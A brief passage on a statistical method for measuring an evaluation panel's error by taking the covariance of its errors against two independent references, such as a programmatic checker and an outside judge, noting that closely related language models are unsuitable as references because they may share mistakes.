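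Two references solve this if their errors are independent of each other and of the panel's. The evaluator computes the panel's error on each answer against each reference, then takes the covariance of the two sets of errors. The references' errors average out in the covariance. A program that checks the answer and a judge from outside the panel would make a suitable pair. Two closely related language models may well make the same mistakes, so they would be unsuitable.
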